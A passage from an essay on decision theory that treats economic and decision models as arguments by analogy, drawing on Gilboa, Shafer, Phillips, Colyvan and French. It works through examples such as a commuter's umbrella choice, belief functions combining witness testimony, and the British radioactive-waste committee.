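If the real problem has 20 objects, a model with 3 objects allows 6,840 matchings, and a model with 10 allows about 670 billion. Gilboa and colleagues prove that deciding whether a perfect analogy exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problems grow. But if the model is small and its size stays fixed, a person or a computer can try all the matchings.

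General rules face the same difficulty, because refuting a rule requires first showing that it applies to a case, which again means finding a match. Complicated rules are therefore hard to test, while simple ones are easy to test and usually false. Economists who want simple models can avoid refutation by presenting them as cases rather than as general rules.

The theorem concerns perfect analogies and the worst case, whereas people usually settle for a rough resemblance that they notice quickly. It also explains only why a simple model is easier to apply, which is no evidence that it will give good results. Gilboa and colleagues aim to describe how economists think, and they rely on their own impressions of the profession. In a 2011 draft of *Economic Models as Analogies*, they call it plausible that analogies are sometimes the best method available, but they don't try to show it.

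### Can an analogy fail?

On this account, Gilboa and colleagues write, "models cannot be wrong" as long as the mathematics is correct. That should worry anyone who relies on a model, because if she acts on it and things go badly, its defenders can always reply that her situation wasn't similar enough to the model. Gilboa and colleagues also observe that economists have an incentive to find their models everywhere, since each new application makes a model more popular and none can refute it.

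Judgements of similarity can also depend on wording. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that economists value axioms for this reason. Many people doubt that a shopper maximises a utility function but find it plausible that her preferences are transitive. They can reasonably hold both views if their doubt is only about what goes on in her head. But when there are finitely many options, anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive chooses exactly like someone who maximises a utility function. So people who think only one of these descriptions fits her purchases are wrong about at least one of them.

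The best reply to the objection is that similarity becomes testable once someone fixes in advance how to measure it and how to turn it into predictions. Suppose a negotiator knows of a theoretical case in which the offer is 1 per cent of the sum and an experiment in which it averages 40 per cent. She decides that her own negotiations resemble the experiment more, and gives the two cases weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Her prediction is

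0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.2 per cent

If she uses these weights in fifty negotiations and the offers average 10 per cent, she has good evidence that the weights are wrong. She can't defend them by deciding afterwards that the fifty negotiations were unusual.

Gilboa and colleagues accept that economic theorists rarely specify a measure of similarity and instead leave the judgement to whoever applies the model. The user can still discipline that judgement by writing down beforehand what has to be true for the model to apply. The commuter's list for her table might say that the forecast is for her own street and that the umbrella's canopy is intact. If she checks that these conditions hold and still gets soaked under her umbrella, either the table or the list needs to change.

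### Expected utility as an argument

Decision analysis may itself be a form of argument by analogy. Shafer holds that an expected utility calculation is an argument that compares one's problem with a gambler's, and that such an argument may be good or bad. He thinks people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world that contains them while they work on the problem. Defenders of Savage often said that his axioms set a standard of rationality, so it didn't matter that real people violated them. Shafer answered that Savage's case for the axioms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

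The memoir *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes the comparison with games of chance. Someone who assigns a probability compares her evidence with a scale of standard examples, such as urns whose contents she knows. The commuter who gives rain a probability of 0.3 is claiming that the sky gives her as much reason to expect rain as she would have to expect a black ball when drawing from an urn with three black balls and seven white ones.

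Not all evidence fits this scale comfortably. Shafer developed an alternative, the theory of belief functions, in which the simplest standard examples are witnesses who may or may not be reliable. Suppose a neighbour tells the commuter that it will rain, and she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he is reliable. If he isn't, his word tells her nothing either way. She therefore gives rain a degree of belief of 0.6, gives dry weather 0, and commits the other 0.4 to neither. If a second neighbour, whose reliability is 0.5, independently predicts rain, her belief in rain becomes

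1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If the second neighbour had only passed on what the first one said, the result would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Both formulas go back to George Hooper, an English bishop who wrote about testimony in the seventeenth century. Savage's formula cannot represent belief that she commits to neither state, so she has to decide which scale suits her evidence before calculating anything.

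Shafer analysed a problem with his own house in Kansas twice, once with ordinary probabilities and once with belief functions. He wanted to remove the wall between the kitchen and the next room, and he knew that one of the two rooms must have been the original building. He had clues from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours. He regarded neither method as a requirement of rationality and judged each by how well it worked on the particular problem.

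He also says that a model should be detailed enough to include whatever the evidence bears on. If Sherlock Holmes has evidence of an inside job, his model must distinguish insiders from outsiders. If another clue suggests that the burglar was tall, the model must also cover whether an insider could have used a stool, because a short insider standing on one could have left the same clue.

In a comment published with *Savage Revisited*, the statistician John Pratt replied that anyone whose decisions conflict with expected utility is incoherent, and that it is "a waste of time" to look for some other kind of rationality. His collaborator Howard Raiffa was less severe. Raiffa, Tversky and David Bell distinguished three standards for models of choice. Descriptive models should match what people choose, normative models should give an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and prescriptive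 models should help people to decide better. But Raiffa still held that expected utility was the one normative ideal, and that prescription should be realistic about how close a person could come to it. Shafer instead compared an analysis to a medicine, which may fail even when there was good reason to prescribe it. Tversky told Shafer that he agreed with him about the overheated rhetoric, but admitted that he also agreed with Raiffa when he talked to Raiffa.

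Pratt's reply defends consistency, but a consistent argument can still be a poor one. The swimmer who entered 2 in both columns of her table broke no axiom. Her comparison with a gambler failed because a gambler's prize is worth the same wherever the wheel stops. A gambler also can't influence the wheel, whereas the driver influenced what happened to her windscreen. And a gambler knows every place the ball can land, unlike the commuter before she read about hail. Someone who applies expected utility to a real problem should be able to explain why the problem resembles a gambler's in these respects, or why the differences don't matter. Shafer's view identifies what has to be argued, but it includes no general method for deciding when the argument is good enough.

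### Idealising a standard

Pratt also assumed that the axioms state what rationality requires. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are idealisations that theorists adopt for convenience, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that water can't be compressed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, for example, requires a person to be able to rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good. Someone who can't rank a career as a violinist against one as a surgeon, even as equally good, breaks this condition. She may be irrational, or theorists may have adopted the condition just because it makes the mathematics easier.

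An idealised standard is harder to check than an idealised fact. A physicist who assumes that a slope has no friction can measure the friction and correct her prediction. Nobody can measure how far the violinist falls short of what rationality requires, because the disagreement is about what it requires. Roussos, who also treats formal theories of rational belief as models, accepts that this has drawbacks. Each model suits only certain purposes, and a conclusion about what someone ought to believe may come from a simplifying assumption about what she can do.

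The commuter's windy mornings are an example. She raised her average score from 7 to 7.5 by looking at the trees before deciding about the umbrella. An ideal person, who could look and calculate without effort, should always do so. But if the effort takes 0.6 off the commuter's average, she does better by leaving the umbrella at home every day, so the ideal person's choice would be bad advice for her.

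Titelbaum, another philosopher who treats formal theories of belief as models, proposes that if a model and a more detailed version of it give conflicting answers about the same story, we should trust the more detailed one. This is sensible for questions about what to believe, but it isn't always safe for choices. Ann followed the more detailed model of her card game and bluffed. She lost more than she would have with the cruder model, because the detailed one still left out the mirror.

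### Requisite models

People who help organisations make decisions need to know when to stop adding detail to a model. In 1984 the psychologist Lawrence Phillips proposed that a model should be requisite, meaning that its form and content are just sufficient to solve the problem. The people responsible for the decision build the model with a specialist, who supplies the method while they supply the judgements. They start with a rough version, and if its recommendation makes them uneasy, they try to find out why. They revise the model if it left something out, or change their minds if their intuition was mistaken. They also vary the numbers to see which ones affect the result. They stop when further work produces no new intuitions about the problem.

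Thoma's year on a boat shows how this might go. Her first table gives the boat 110 and staying at home 100, but she feels uneasy and realises that she is worried about money. Suppose that going broke would reduce the value of the year at sea to 20. If the chance of going broke is q, the boat is worth

(1 − q) × 110 + q × 20 = 110 − 90q

This is below 100 when q is above 1/9, so she now knows to stay at home if she thinks the chance is much more than one in nine, and she can look at her savings. If nothing else about the choice bothers her after that, the model is requisite.

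Phillips later helped with a much larger analysis for a committee that the British government set up in 2003 to recommend how to manage the country's radioactive waste. Specialists scored the options on criteria such as safety, cost and the burden on future generations. The committee's members, whose values differed, weighted the criteria. Deep underground disposal did better than long-term storage over a wide range of weights, and in 2006 the committee recommended it, with safe storage in the meantime.

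Varying the weights showed that people with different values could accept the same recommendation, but it didn't test whether the specialists' scores were correct, because those stayed the same throughout. Two scientists, David Ball and Keith Baverstock, had left the committee in 2005 and criticised it for making too little use of scientific expertise. The remaining members' agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the scores were correct than it would have been if Ball and Baverstock had stayed and come to agree.

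A group can also agree because its members share a mistake. If everyone in the commuter's family plans the day from the phone that still shows the forecast for another city, they may discuss the umbrella until nobody has any new intuitions, and the model will still be about the wrong place. Phillips could answer that a requisite model represents the group's shared understanding and is meant to help them act. Their unease is also useful evidence when they have experience of the problem, because it often points to something they know but haven't put in the model. But it can't reveal what none of them suspects, so someone also has to check the model against the world, as the commuter does when she opens the umbrella.

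### Several small worlds at once

Sometimes a group can't agree on a single model because its members are deeply uncertain about something that affects everything else. The statistician Simon French suggests building several small worlds and analysing the decision separately in each. Each world fixes the deep uncertainties in a different way, and the usual probabilities and utilities cover the rest. The group then compares the results and discusses what to do, without having to give the worlds themselves probabilities.

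Suppose the commuter has moved to a new town and has no idea whether rainy days there are calm or windy. She can also wear a heavy raincoat, which keeps her dry in any wind but is uncomfortable, so it scores 7.5.

| | If rainy days are calm | If rainy days are windy |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 5.6 |
| Leave the umbrella | 7 | 7 |
| Wear the raincoat | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The raincoat is best in the windy world and only 0.5 behind the umbrella in the calm one, so she may choose it without estimating how likely wind is. A follower of Savage would object that her choice still implies an estimate. If w is the probability of the windy world, the umbrella's expected score is 8 − 2.4w, which is more than the raincoat's 7.5 when w is below about 0.21. By choosing the raincoat, she acts as if wind were at least that likely.

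She could reply that it is easier to judge whether the chance of wind is above or below one in five than to give an exact probability, and that the separate columns showed her which judgement she needed to make. The columns can't show her the results in a world she didn't think to include, such as one where the streets flood and she needs boots.
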